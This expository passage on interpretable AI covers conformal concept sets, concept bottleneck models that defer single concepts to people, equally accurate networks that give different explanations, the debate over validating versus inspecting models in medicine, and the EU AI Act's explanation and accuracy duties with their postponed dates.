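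On chest X-rays, with a target of 90% for both sets, Cococo's concept sets held 2.9 combinations on average, compared with 5.3 for an earlier method that revised only the answers. Its answer sets had 1.6 members on average and contained the right answer 88% of the time. But its concept sets contained the right combination only 83% of the time, down from 91%. The design causes this drop, because when the answer set misses the right answer, the rule may also remove the right concepts. With two targets of 90%, the method guarantees only 80% for each set, even if the rule is perfect.

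The rule can also be incomplete. In the object task, dogs and horses have identical concepts, as do cars and lorries. The guarantee for the answers fell to 62%, although the sets contained the right answer 89% of the time in practice.

In the digit task, the concept sets contained all 100 possible pairs of digits before the revision. These sets were useless for reading the digits, but they accurately reflected that the network had not learned what the digits meant. Cococo reduced the sets to about 12 pairs on average, which looks much more informative. But the original sets excluded nothing, so the whole reduction came from the predicted sums and the rules of addition. A user who saw only the 12 pairs could easily think the network had some ability to recognise digits.

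Doctors can't use large sets, so the researchers also tried fixing the size of the sets in advance and letting the guarantee vary. With at most two answers and five concept combinations per X-ray, the sets contained the right answer 91% of the time and the right concepts 89% of the time, above the guaranteed minimums of 82% and 77%. These are good results for such small sets. But the procedure needs labelled concepts for the calibration cases, and the experiments didn't test whether the sets helped doctors make better decisions.

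### Passing part of a decision to a person

*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that can pass single concepts to a person, whereas a network that abstains passes on the whole case. Each concept detector can output "present", "absent" or "defer to a person", and the final step can also either give an answer or defer. The training data include people's answers as well as the correct ones, so the network can learn where people are more likely to be right than it is. The engineer sets a penalty for deferring, since otherwise the network might defer on everything.

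One experiment used everyday photographs in ten classes, with concepts that couldn't fully separate the classes (deer and cats, for example, had the same concepts). With no penalty for asking people, a concept network that could hand over both concepts and final answers formed a team with them that was right 98.4% of the time, and the network gave 82% of the final answers itself. The team was right 91.9% of the time when the network could hand over only the final answer, and 90.7% when it could hand over only concepts. An ordinary network that could hand over its final answer reached 94.7%. At the highest penalty tested, the concept network fell to 82.9% and the ordinary one to 87.8%.

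The 98.4% is optimistic because the people answering questions about concepts were simulated and always answered correctly. The concept labels also described each class as a whole, like the bird attributes that Koh and colleagues used, so correct answers could help identify the class.

A second experiment, on birds, used simulated people who made mistakes about attributes but always knew the species. When the penalty for asking them was low, the network passed them nearly every bird, so the accuracy of close to 100% was mostly theirs. At higher penalties, the network classified 75% to 89% of the birds itself, and asking about attributes did not help because the people were not reliable enough about them.

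In one case from that experiment, the network was given an image of a sparrow and requested information about five of the 112 attributes. Grass hid part of the bird's underside, the shape of its bill was unclear, and its back was hardly visible. Some of the answers were wrong, but they still changed the network's classification from the wrong species to the right one. The case is a good example of requesting the right attributes, but the researchers selected it, and real users may not answer as the simulated ones did.

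### Equal accuracy, different reasons

Suppose two networks that diagnose moles are each 90% accurate. Network A computes the logit for melanoma as −2 + 4 × (irregular border), and network B as −2 + 4 × (several colours). In a test set of 1,000 moles, 900 have both signs or neither, so the networks agree on them. The other 100 have only one sign, so the networks give opposite diagnoses. If A diagnoses 50 of these correctly, B diagnoses the other 50 correctly, and their error rates are the same.

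When a patient's mole has both signs, networks A and B each give a melanoma probability of 88%. Network A's explanation is the irregular border, and network B's is the colours. Each explanation is faithful to its own network, but the data don't show which network to prefer.

Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that infinitely many explanations may fit any finite set of decisions, but only one matches the process that produced them. Interpretability by design can supply that explanation for a given network, but it can't show that the network's reason is the only one the data support, or even the best one. Rudin's hope of finding an accurate and readable model rests on a large Rashomon set, which is a collection of equally good models. The same large set causes this problem, because it probably contains many models that disagree about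 the reasons.

The reason given for a decision is therefore a fact about one network, which matters most to people who act on that reason. If a bank's network refuses a loan because of the applicant's debts, the applicant may spend a year paying them off. If the bank has meanwhile switched to an equally accurate network that relies on income, the bank may refuse the loan again, even though both explanations were true when given.

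Disagreement between networks can also help identify unreliable diagnoses. If a hospital runs both mole networks, they will give opposite answers for the 100 moles with only one sign. Each network is wrong about half of those moles, so the hospital should send those cases to a doctor. For moles with both signs, the networks give the same diagnosis for different reasons, which doesn't by itself suggest that the diagnosis is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two networks that learned from the same photographs can make the same mistake.

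### Validation or inspection

Some philosophers and medical researchers conclude that hospitals should care mainly about tested performance. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and plausible theories about the body have often supported treatments that proved useless or harmful. London concludes that explaining a result can matter less than being able to produce it and verify its accuracy.

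Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma reached a similar view in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). If people need an explanation before they can trust an algorithm, they also need a reason to trust the explanation, and a further explanation only postpones the problem. Durán and Jongsma would base trust on evidence that the whole process is reliable, including validation, tests of whether results hold up when conditions change, the record of earlier uses, and expert knowledge. They add that a reliable result doesn't settle what a doctor should do with it.

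In the same year, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warned in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* against using explanations to justify individual decisions. A heat map may show that a network used the right part of an X-ray, but the doctor still has to guess whether the features it used there were medically relevant. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, including on data from other hospitals. They mainly criticize post-hoc explanations, so their argument applies less directly to a network that computes its answer from the explanation it displays. But a doctor who sees "irregular border 0.9" from such a network also has to guess which features of the image the encoder used to produce that score.

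Rudin had already raised the main objection to relying on tests, which is that people who inspect a readable model can find faults that tests miss because the test data share them. The best example is the pneumonia model, whose dangerous pattern about asthma raised its score on the test data.

Those who agree with London could reply that this was the wrong test. The model predicted deaths under existing care, but the hospital wanted to know whom it could safely send home. A trial of the model's admission decisions would have measured that, but patients with asthma might have died in it. The doctors discovered the danger by reading the rule, without putting anyone at risk.

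London and the others have the stronger case on how often a network is right, because inspection doesn't produce an error rate. A model that passes inspection may have faults that its inspectors didn't recognise, and in the experiments with apartments and birds, people who could see how a model worked still accepted many of its mistakes. Rudin's argument is strongest before the test, when engineers have to decide what to test. If they find a strange rule about asthma, or a concept for cyclists that stays near zero when a cyclist is nearby, they know which cases to collect. They can then use those cases to find out how serious the fault is and whether a repair worked. Durán and Jongsma's approach allows for this, since they count expert knowledge as evidence.

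### Separate duties in European law

The European Union's AI Act treats explanation and reliability as separate duties. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to supply instructions and to design the systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide, notes that this right applies even when a person was involved in the decision. An organisation could meet that duty by accurately explaining a wrong decision. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 15 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products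 such as medical devices. Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, but it covers only the listed uses, and the rules that classify those as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so its practical effect before then is unclear. The technical standards for showing compliance are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one as published, which covers quality management.
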